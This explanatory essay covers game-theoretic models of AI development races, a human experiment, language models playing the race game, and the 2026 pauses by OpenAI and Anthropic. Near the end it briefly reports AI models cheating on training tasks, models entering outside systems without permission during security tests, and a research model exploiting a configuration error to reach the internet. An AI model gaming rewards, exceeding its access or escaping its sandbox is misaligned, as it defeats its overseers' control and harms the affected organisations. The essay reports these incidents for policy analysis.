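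### Developers with unequal numbers of rivals

Every developer in that population can meet and copy every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead placed developers on networks where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. Giving everyone four or eight neighbours on a grid made almost no difference. In networks where a few developers have many rivals and most have few, unsafe play became much less common in short races, and the dilemma zone shrank but didn't disappear.

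A likely reason is that a developer's success is the sum of its earnings from all its races, so its neighbours tend to copy a well-connected developer. Its earnings fall if they copy it in playing UNSAFE, but hold up if they copy it in playing SAFE. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of rivals, most of the benefit of the unequal network disappeared.

They also made some of the best-connected developers play SAFE permanently. In short races, doing this to a small minority greatly reduced unsafe play among the rest. In long races, one such developer in a population of 1,000 was usually enough to make everyone play SAFE, even when the developers would have earned more by taking risks.

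This seems to support regulating the most influential companies first. The result may apply better to the wider industry, in which hundreds of smaller developers could imitate a few large ones, than to the leading AI labs. Those labs all compete with one another, and the network makes no difference when every player is connected to every other.

### What people did in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online to test a version of the race, and 340 completed the experiment. Those who finished received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices. Each participant played a company competing with one other company, and both could see all past moves and the current positions.

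Playing SAFE moved a participant forward one step, and playing UNSAFE moved them 1.5. The payoffs per round were the same as in the worked example, excluding the prize: 1 unit (2p) each if both played SAFE, 2 each if both played UNSAFE, and 2.4 for the unsafe player and 0.6 for the safe one if their choices differed. The race ended at random rather than at a fixed finishing line. It lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units (£2), and players who tied got half each.

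The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner who had played UNSAFE in half the rounds, in a group with a maximum risk of 60 percent, had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Losers kept their earnings no matter how often they had played UNSAFE.

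| Maximum risk | People's UNSAFE choices | Prediction with strong copying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 56% | 2% |

The figures for people leave out the first round. The predictions come from an evolutionary model of this game, with a fourth strategy that starts UNSAFE and then copies the rival. People changed their behaviour far less than the model predicted. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, people still chose UNSAFE more than half the time, even though two players who always chose UNSAFE could expect only 6.8 units each, compared with 59 each for two who always chose SAFE.

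Fernández Domingos and Han could fit the model to these results only by making it much noisier. In the best fit, players try a random strategy 5 percent of the time, and β is so low that they have only a 62 percent chance of adopting a strategy that earns 50 units more. The fitted model reproduces the general pattern, but with that much randomness, the fit is weak evidence that copying success explains what people did.

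The data didn't support the researchers' predictions that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, or that attitudes to risk would influence how often they played UNSAFE. Each participant chose one of six gambles before the race as a measure of their attitude to risk. Neither this choice nor age, sex or nationality predicted unsafe play. People played UNSAFE more at 10 percent than at the higher levels, but the researchers added that group later, and the difference was no longer statistically clear once they accounted for events during the race.

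### How much falling behind mattered

The rival's last move was a much better predictor. When neither player was ahead and a participant had just played SAFE, the odds of choosing UNSAFE next were about 83 percent higher if the rival had just played UNSAFE. That would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing UNSAFE to about 65 percent.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen SAFE, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing UNSAFE by about 34 percent, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and rose to 0.113 when the analysis left out the participant's first-round choice.

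The direction also depends on what had just happened. Adding up the coefficients of the same statistical model gives these effects:

| Last round | Change in odds of UNSAFE for each step further behind |
|---|---|
| Both played SAFE | +34% |
| Only the rival played UNSAFE | +8% |
| Only the participant played UNSAFE | −16% |
| Both played UNSAFE | −19% |

Participants who had just played UNSAFE were therefore more likely to play it again if they were ahead. A simpler analysis, which assumes the same effect in all four situations, found no clear effect of position. The first result may partly reflect differences between people, since someone inclined to play UNSAFE will both get ahead and keep playing UNSAFE. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their figures are associations and don't isolate the effect of one round on the next. The experiment is better evidence that people respond to a rival's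 risk-taking than that they take risks because they are behind.

The rules also gave followers an unusual reason to play UNSAFE. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a participant who was certain to lose risked nothing by doing so. A real lab that skips safety tests to catch up can cause a disaster even if it never takes the lead.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, chose UNSAFE 17 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent, close to the human average of 56 percent. The three Google Gemini models chose it between 73 and 83 percent of the time.

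Individual people varied much more than individual runs of the same AI model. Pham and colleagues sorted play in the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. The human participants produced all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two. The model played UNSAFE almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, which is closer to the evolutionary prediction than to how people played.

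The AI models also differed in what they responded to. When Pham and colleagues used events in the race to predict each player's next move, the rival's last move had 48 percent of the weight for people and 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4 percent for GPT-5-nano. The strongest predictor for GPT-5-nano was the gap between the players. In races with three to five players, it chose UNSAFE 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last. But when its instructions described it as more willing to take risks, it chose UNSAFE more often when leading than when last.

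Pham and colleagues tested five models with such instructions. In all five, going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, whereas people's own attitudes to risk had made almost no difference. A researcher who simulates an AI race with language models may therefore learn more about the instructions than about competition.

It is also unclear how well the AI models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different and fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 22 percent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. Newer models may do much better, but a model that plays UNSAFE 54 percent of the time isn't necessarily choosing the way people do.

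### What would count as evidence from real labs

The experiments differ most from real labs in their stakes. A participant could lose a few pounds, decided alone and would never meet the rival again. A lab risks billions of dollars and harm to other people, and its board, staff and regulators may object. These differences could make labs more careful than the participants. Labs could also be less careful, because they bear only part of the risk they create, whereas participants bore all of it.

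Players tend to answer a rival's unsafe move with one of their own, and this finding is the most likely to carry over to frontier labs because it fits many earlier experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas. There is less reason to expect all trailing labs to behave alike, since a lab can respond to falling behind without cutting safety. In the patent-race models, a follower may drop out if quitting saves money, and Meta responded to falling behind in 2025 largely by spending more and hiring from competitors.

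Fernández Domingos and Han say that direct evidence on racing and unsafe development is limited. A study of real labs could record how far behind each lab was before every major release, how long it tested the model, whether outsiders could test the final version, and whether it weakened any earlier safety commitment. Comparing the same lab when it was ahead and when it was behind would be better than comparing different labs, because careful habits may themselves slow a lab down.

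Even then, a lab might get ahead by cutting corners, which would make leaders look reckless and hide any effect of falling behind. The best evidence would be a lab shortening its testing schedule after a rival's unexpected release showed that it was further behind than it thought. The lab's own earlier carelessness could not explain that change in its position. Showing a pattern would require internal schedules from several labs, which labs rarely publish.

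Public measures of safety can also mislead. A trailing lab might test a model for less time because the model is weaker and less dangerous, and a lab that reports its accidents will look worse than one that conceals them. It may also be unclear which lab is behind. Someone who counted only publicly released models would see OpenAI as a leader taking a risk when it released GPT-5.5, while someone who also counted Anthropic's restricted Mythos might see OpenAI as a follower trying to catch up.

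## Fudenberg and Koh: when rivals choose to slow down

If labs respond to each other's risky moves, as people did in the race experiments, they could also respond to restraint with restraint. Two 2026 papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when profit alone would lead them to do so. In both papers, two labs watch each other's progress, and a disaster would permanently end both labs' profits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, models a similar disaster but concludes that the prospect of it won't slow anyone down.

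### Racing past a safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each lab chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A lab at full speed gains one unit of capability per unit of time. A safety threshold, representing how much capability researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g. Since g is less than 1, labs at full speed eventually pass the threshold. There is no danger until the leader passes it. Both labs then face a hazard rate of disaster, even if the follower is still below the threshold.

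Before a disaster, a lab's profit per unit of time is

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

Each lab's own progress raises its profit at a rate of α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of β. Since α is larger than β, both labs earn more if they advance together. They discount future profit at a rate of r.

With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, the result depends on the hazard above the threshold as follows:

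| Hazard | Range in the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing |
| Between the two boundaries | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing |

The lower boundary comes from comparing what each lab's profits are worth if both race and if both pace, which means moving along the threshold at speed g. Profits grow at a rate of 1 if both race and 0.5 if both pace. Racing adds 0.5 to the growth rate, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. If each lab's profit starts at 1 per unit of time, pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4, and racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + hazard). At a hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 0.435, so neither lab wants an agreement to slow down. Each can also secure at least 0.435 by racing, whatever its rival does, because a slower rival would only raise its profits.

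To find the upper boundary, suppose a leader is exactly at the threshold and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows down to the speed of safety research, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α, or 1.0, but it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds 1.0. When both labs slow down, each loses only 0.5 in growth, because it also benefits from its rival's slower progress. The gap between the boundaries is (1 − g)β, so the more a rival's progress hurts a lab, the wider the range of hazards where the outcome depends on what each lab expects the other to do.

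At a hazard of 0.7, which is in this range, pacing is worth 0.4 to each lab and racing only 0.37. But a lab can't get the better outcome by itself. In one of the paper's examples, the danger is equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.9, and the leader is at the threshold with its rival 0.1 behind. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up and racing then resumes, the leader gets 0.340, less than the 0.345 it gets from racing immediately. If the rival also paces once it has caught up, the leader gets 0.370. The leader has to decide whether to slow down before it knows whether the rival will pace.

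### Starting too late

Even labs willing to pace may keep racing if they are already far past the threshold. In this model, existing systems remain unsafe during a pause until safety research catches up. With a hazard of 0.7, two equally advanced labs would pause if catching up took less than about 0.07 units of time. If it took longer, they would keep racing, because pausing would mean giving up too much growth while still facing the hazard. If the labs delay agreeing to slow down, both could therefore become unwilling to do it later, even if nothing else had changed.

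Faster safety research helps because it reduces the growth that labs give up by pacing. With a constant hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the boundaries to 0.1 and 0.2. But if the hazard increases in proportion to the distance past the threshold, faster safety research also means that racing labs move into danger more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as capability.

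Fudenberg and Koh find that if labs are patient enough, both can sometimes earn more by taking turns to develop beyond the threshold than by pacing. Labs could therefore keep an agreement because it is profitable, even though it exposes everyone to danger.

### How long cheating can stay hidden

Fudenberg and Koh assume a fixed lag, L, between building a model and deploying it, during which the lab uses the model only internally. Only deployed models are visible to the rival, bring in profit and create danger. Each lab paces as long as the rival's deployed models are consistent with pacing. If they stop being consistent with it, the lab races forever.

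A lab that cheats therefore gets a period of length L in which its own deployed capability grows at speed 1 while its rival's grows at 0.5. Its profit grows at 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5, or 1.5. After discounting at 3 and allowing for a hazard of 0.7, the value of its future profits falls at 2.2 per unit of time. Once the rival's faster models come out, the cheater's profit growth drops to 1 and the value falls at 2.7. Adding the two periods together gives the value of cheating,

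B(L) = 1/2.2 − (1/2.2 − 1/2.7) × e^(−2.2L).

Fudenberg and Koh call the value of honest pacing P(0), which is 0.4 here. Setting B(L) = P(0) gives e^(−2.2L) = 0.648, so L = 0.197. Pacing can survive if cheating is detected within about 0.2 units of time, but if the lag is longer, each lab does better by cheating.

The same calculation at other hazards gives:

| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing |
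|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

The model doesn't fix the length of a time unit, so it has to be inferred from the other rates. If a unit is a year, the limit of 0.197 is ten weeks. But a discount rate of 3 then means that a dollar of profit a year away is worth 5 cents today, and a hazard of 0.7 means a 50 percent chance of disaster within a year of passing the threshold. If labs discount at 10 percent a year instead, a unit is 30 years, the limit is almost six years and the hazard is about 2.3 percent a year. The example therefore doesn't establish a ten-week limit on keeping models internal, and Anthropic's six or more weeks of internal use of Mythos can't be judged against it.

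Measuring the limit in profit avoids this problem. After 0.197 units of racing, the cheater's profit is 22 percent higher than it would have been with honest pacing, however long a unit is. At a hazard of 0.7, the rival therefore has to detect the cheating before the gain exceeds 22 percent. A detection lag of a few weeks could be harmless if capability brings in customers slowly, but it could make pacing break down if a short lead is very valuable.

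Fudenberg and Koh conclude that labs can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators such as METR work inside the company. This commitment makes pacing possible at more hazard levels but doesn't guarantee it. With any deployment lag, racing together remains an equilibrium at every hazard level. If two labs are level and one expects the other to race, slowing down only lets the rival take the lead and expose both labs to the danger.

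### When stopping is permanent

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a lab that stops can't start again. The hazard depends on the most advanced lab's technology and disappears once both labs have stopped. Going further raises all of a lab's future profit by some proportion but risks losing everything, so the lab should stop when the hazard exceeds that proportional gain.

When labs see each other's decisions immediately, there is a lower and an upper limit on how far the technology goes. The lower limit is where a lab would stop if its rival had never left the starting point. The upper limit is where a lab would stop if it were level with its rival and wrongly believed the rival was about to stop. To that lab, the rival always seems about to fall behind, leaving a little more market share to win.

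In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two labs share a market, and a lead of one unit of technology gives the leader 73 percent of it. The market's value to each lab also grows at a rate of 0.3 per unit of that lab's own technology. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4 per unit. When the labs are level, the gain from advancing is 0.8, with 0.3 from the larger market and 0.5 from taking the rival's customers. The hazard reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 units, which is the upper limit. The lower limit is about 1.9 units. The probability of a disaster on the way is 44 percent for the lower limit and 78 percent for the upper. If technology had no effect on market shares, both limits would be 1.0 and the probability would be 22 percent.

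The upper limit holds because a lab that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too. Once the first lab's technology stops advancing, the rival has less to gain from continuing than to lose from a disaster, so the labs don't need promises or punishments. Both may reach the upper limit, or one may stop earlier to make further progress less valuable to its rival, which then also stops before the limit. They never stop at the same time below the limit, because each would rather continue if it saw the other stop.

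### When news of a stop arrives late

If a lab stops and its rival doesn't see this immediately, the lab loses ground while the rival continues, and a disaster may happen before the rival notices. In an example with a constant hazard of 1, Fudenberg and Koh set α at 0.5, β at 0.25 and the discount rate at 0.1. With immediate detection, both labs stop at once. Each then safely keeps its current profit, which is worth 10 if profit is 1 per unit of time. Racing forever is worth about 1.2, and stopping while the rival never stops is worth about 0.7.

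Racing forever is an equilibrium if a stop takes more than 15 units of time on average to become visible. If it takes less, every equilibrium ends with both labs stopping. At 15 units, the rival notices the stop before a disaster only one time in 16. Detection can be this slow because a safe stop is worth more than eight times as much as continuing, so even a small chance of one justifies stopping. With a lower hazard, detection would have to be much faster.

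Above the boundary, each lab would rather stop second and gain a small lead. Both may therefore keep going for a while, each waiting for the other to stop, in what economists call a war of attrition. The contest is shorter when labs learn sooner that a rival has stopped, because the second lab to stop has less time to build a lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that, when detection is fast, the average overshoot beyond the upper limit is at most roughly proportional to the average detection delay.

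### Three levels of trust

A lab may also suspect that its rival would never stop, whatever it saw. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by giving each lab some probability of being a "crazy" type that always continues. In their model, trust is the probability a lab assigns to its rival being rational.

In the same example, with an average delay of two units, the results divide into three ranges:

- If trust is below about 9 percent, every equilibrium races to ruin, even when both labs are in fact rational.
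- Between 9 and 17 percent, rational labs may all stop immediately or all race forever.
- Above 17 percent, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival is too likely to hold out. Endless racing by two rational labs then becomes less likely as trust rises, and at 50 percent trust its probability is at most about 4 percent.

These levels are low because a hazard of 1 leaves a lab with little to lose by stopping. If the hazard were 0.6, the labs would race to ruin whenever trust was below 38 percent. The numbers are therefore a poor guide to how much trust real labs would need, but they show that a more dangerous technology can make cooperation possible between labs that barely trust each other.

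### Why better monitoring can hurt at first

Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped makes it harder for labs to stop at the same time, but it helps when one lab stops first and hopes its rival will follow. If labs plan to stop together, each is tempted to carry on until it sees proof that the other really stopped. Fast detection shortens the wait for that proof, which makes carrying on more tempting. If one lab stops first, fast detection leads a rational rival to follow sooner.

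The table shows both effects for labs with 8.3 percent trust in each other. Stopping when the rival is crazy carries an expected loss of 0.40, so a lab stops only if its expected gain from stopping when the rival is rational is larger.

| Average delay | Gain from stopping together instead of waiting for proof | Gain from stopping first instead of racing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 0.49 | 0.08 | Stopping together is possible |
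| 1 unit | 0.26 | 0.29 | Labs race forever |
| 0.5 units | 0.16 | 0.42 | Stopping first is worthwhile |

Cutting the delay from four units to one therefore eliminates an equilibrium in which rational labs stop immediately. Cutting it further to half a unit makes it worthwhile for a lab to be the first to stop, but with so little trust, Fudenberg and Koh's theorem still allows up to a 90 percent chance that two rational labs race forever. Increasing trust would help far more than improving monitoring further.

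Faster monitoring can do harm in *Racing to Ruin*, but in the model with reversible pacing, a shorter monitoring lag always makes pacing easier to sustain. A lab in that model can respond to cheating by speeding up again, so stopping doesn't leave it helpless. This is an argument for starting with a temporary slowdown that either lab can end, rather than a permanent stop. A temporary slowdown would also give the labs time to learn whether they can trust each other, although neither paper models this.

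### Why the disaster drops out of Tan's model

Tan's two players compete to deploy AGI first, and the first deployment ends the game. Deployment costs I. The AGI is safe with probability π and worth V to the leader, while an unsafe one costs each player D. If the second player gets nothing, the payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a player leads or follows, so the advantage of leading is πV − I, regardless of D. A player prefers to lead when V exceeds I/π, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. In the range between these thresholds, which Tan calls the suicide region, players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

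With I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 200, the region runs from 12.5 to 62.5. At V = 50, the leader expects −10 and the follower −40, so each player would rather lead. Doubling D lowers the payoffs to −50 and −80, but leading is still better by 30. The bigger disaster also widens the region by raising its upper end to 112.5.

These payoffs leave out the case where neither player deploys and both get 0, which is better than −10. A player who expected its rival to wait would wait too, and the size of the disaster would matter again. The opposite conclusion comes from assuming that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race has already begun and that the other side will accelerate by default, which no one can influence.

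Fudenberg and Koh get a similar result under a similar assumption. If two labs are level and one will race whatever happens, the other can't reduce the danger by slowing down. In their model, labs slow down only when doing so could change what the rival does next, or when a leader can keep the whole frontier safe for a while. The dispute is therefore mainly about how rivals behave, not about the mathematics of a shared disaster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a lab that races because it expects its rival to race helps make its own prediction come true.

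Under Tan's assumption, monitoring may let the leader take its time if it shows that the rival is still far from deployment, but a lab that sees its rival getting close may rush out an unsafe system before it loses. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, however, labs have time to respond after they observe a change of speed. These models better fit a long period of gradual progress, while Tan's would better fit a last step that gave the winner complete control.

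Tan proposes closing the suicide region by making the deploying player liable for unsafe deployment or by giving the follower part of the prize. With D = 200 and the other numbers above, either a liability of 400 or a 44 percent share for the follower would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both players together. Players would have to post the liability money in advance, since nobody could collect it after a global catastrophe. Tan accepts that no company or government could post enough to cover such a loss, so liability would work better for smaller disasters.

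### When labs disagree about the risk

Labs may also race because each thinks it is safer than the other, though they can't both be right. In Tan's model, this belief adds a "saviour premium" to the advantage of leading, equal to D times the difference in safety. If a lab believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.75, then with D = 200 the premium is 10. That covers the cost of deployment, so the lab would deploy first even if a safe AGI had no commercial value to it. A larger disaster now makes the lab more eager to win.

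Labs may disagree about the danger of AGI in general too. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, compares the value of winning, W, with the loss from doom, D. If the other side pauses and building AGI leads to doom with probability q, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD. It is better to pause if

q > W/(W + D).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the cutoff is 10 percent. Below it, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, while above it each lab wants to pause if the other does, so a believable assurance could be enough to get both to pause. The cutoff doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because that matters only when a lab expects its rival to keep going.

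The argument is weaker when the labs disagree about the probability of doom. If one lab thinks it is 5 percent and another thinks it is 20 percent, the first will build AGI regardless of what the second does. Pausing would then no longer prevent the danger, so the second lab expects to do better by racing, and the lower estimate determines what both labs do.

According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given probabilities of at least 10 percent, while Sam Altman has said only that the risk is "not zero" and Demis Hassabis that it is probably "non-negligible". These statements don't show which side of the cutoff each lab is on, because that also depends on how much each man values winning, and a chief executive's personal estimate may not determine what the company does.

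Disagreement can also explain the "crazy" type in *Racing to Ruin*. In the example with a hazard of 1, a lab that believes the hazard is 0.4 will keep going even after its rival stops, because its gain from advancing is 0.5. Its rival can't tell it apart from a lab that ignores danger. If both labs accept the same evidence about how dangerous their systems are, that might therefore build more trust than a promise to stop, because a lab can rely on its rival's promise only as far as the rival has reasons to keep it.

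### Unequal labs

Fudenberg and Koh's labs may be at different stages, but they have the same costs and profits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states with unequal chances of winning. Each either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For a range of parameter values, the leader pauses but the follower races to take advantage of the pause.

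A simplified version shows why. The leader would win 90 percent of the time if both paused, and the follower would win half the time if it raced against a pausing leader. A follower that won by racing would have a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is a loss of C. The leader has little reason to race, since it can hardly improve on 0.9. The follower expects 0.1 from pausing and 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.15C) from racing, so it races unless a catastrophe is at least 4.3 times as bad as a win is good.

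The follower is more worrying here than in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where it also races to catch up but adds no danger while it remains below the safety threshold, because Roussel and colleagues let a follower overtake by taking fewer precautions. A trailing lab's speed gives the leader no reason to give up pacing if the lab can close the gap only by reaching capabilities that the leader already handles safely. But if the trailing lab can jump ahead with an untested system, the leader has to worry about it much earlier.

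### Who makes safety advance?

In the pacing model, safety research advances at speed g whatever the labs do, and nobody pays for it. If labs could raise g from 0.5 to 0.7, the boundaries in the first example would fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and racing at every stage would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.7. But both labs would benefit whoever paid, so each would have a reason to leave the work to the other. Safety researchers may also need to study the newest models. If so, slower capability progress could slow safety research too, and pacing would be less attractive than it is in the model.

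The labs in these models also have no concern for the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that labs would pace more readily if they counted the harm a disaster would do to others. At a hazard just below the lower boundary of 0.5, both labs prefer to race even if a disaster would kill millions of people, because they count only their own lost profits. Cooperation between them wouldn't help in that case.

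The pacing result in *Racing to Ruin* covers only two labs, although the argument for the upper limit extends to any number as long as each sees the others stop immediately. The frontier in that model depends on the most advanced lab, so one lab that refused to pace could push it past the threshold for all of them once it took the lead.

Finally, the danger may continue after development ends. If a lab in *Racing to Ruin* permanently faces the hazard it has reached, it should compare its gain from advancing with the growth of the hazard divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. In the market-share example, that ratio is always below 0.4, while two labs that are level gain 0.8 by advancing, so the upper limit disappears. A constant increase in danger would also make labs less cautious, because they would have less future profit to protect. Pausing would still make sense if safety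 research could later remove the danger, as it does in the pacing model.

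## The pauses and pledges of 2026 as a test of the models

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed parts of their own development, although no law or agreement between labs required it. In static race models, a lab has little reason to do this, because its rivals' choices don't depend on what it does. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a lab may slow down if the danger is high enough, or if rivals can see its restraint and respond with their own. The year's events are a rough test of these predictions.

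### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever others do from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the second group that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix adds commitments that apply only if Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The Edge Singapore reported that Anthropic would no longer delay dangerous development if it believed it lacked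 a significant lead over a competitor.

Both conditions look like features of race models. In the public-information version of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader that is barely ahead also takes few precautions. The commitments that depend on what competitors do resemble pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The rewrite also fits the prediction that a lab won't keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage unless others do the same. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make such promises "if competitors are blazing ahead". By its own account, Anthropic hadn't yet faced that situation when it gave up the promise.

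But competition wasn't the only reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible", a problem that even a lab with no rivals would have.

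Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. In Gan's calibration, however, one lab's near-total restraint still achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. The conclusions differ because Gan assumes that all labs are equally careful. Restraint by the most careful lab would help less and could do harm, so Anthropic's argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals.

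The original policy had some influence on competitors. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. This is evidence that labs copy each other's restraint when the burden is small, since Anthropic also says it could meet the standards of the time without an unreasonable burden. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the new policy four more times, and that month's version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had an appendix about competitors.

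### The spring freeze and the summer pauses

Two months after dropping its promise, Anthropic nevertheless slowed its work on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company was creating practice tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in over 10 percent of them, including tasks that a model could win by cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features.

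A static race model can explain Anthropic's freeze without assuming any concern for the public. An AI model that learns to cheat in training is a worse product, so better training probably made up for some of the lost time. The freeze is also poor evidence for reciprocal restraint, because Anthropic didn't describe it until August 31, too late for rivals to respond.

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission during security tests. In response, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to check the safeguards. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models,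 briefly suspended its own tests, and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

A separate delay at OpenAI is closer to what Fudenberg and Koh mean by pacing, because the lab was waiting for safety to catch up with capability. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own safety framework required. OpenAI was reacting to test results, and Astra had played no part in the July incident.

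The wait was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and said the safeguards were strong enough for release. It revealed that the large training run had restarted on August 28. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety is a threshold that both labs can see but neither controls. OpenAI, by contrast, set the threshold itself, measured its distance from it and decided when it had done enough.

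### Calls for everyone to slow down

By late August, the discussion had widened from what one lab should do to what all of them should do. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on pacing. The company itself said it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible.

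In September, Dario Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing capability development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

This agreement among rivals is weak evidence of which game they are playing, because every lab would want a rule that binds them all whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or one where each lab wants to slow down if the others do. The two games differ in what a lab would do without enforcement if it were confident that its rivals had slowed, and an endorsement doesn't show that.

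The critics' explanation fits the same statements. Labs could want a common rule because they fear AI, because the rule would save them money, as it does in the basic contest, or for both reasons.

### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates the discovery to September 20. Training resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the flaws they found.

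Late in September, Reuters also cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after internal safety tests. Giving up a release is a bigger commercial sacrifice than stopping some training for a few days. But GPT-6.2 Astra put OpenAI level with Anthropic in November, so OpenAI probably lost some sales and kept its place at the frontier.

### How late the news reached rivals

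Rivals can answer restraint only if they know about it, and they can go on answering it safely only if they find out when it ends. The labs were slow to say when their slowdowns were over:

| Slowdown | Ended | Lab disclosed the end |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's freeze on changes to training tasks | After about a month, having begun in April | August 31 |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | By August 18 | August 18 |
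| OpenAI's hold on its largest training run | August 28 | September 1 |
| Anthropic's pause of riskier training tasks | Mostly over by August 31 | August 31 |
| OpenAI's second pause | October 1 | October 23 |

The last gap, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), was twice as long as the pause. OpenAI hadn't promised to stay paused for any fixed time, so it broke no agreement. But a rival that had stopped in response and relied on public announcements would have stayed idle for three weeks while OpenAI trained. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing breaks down in this situation if the lag is long enough.

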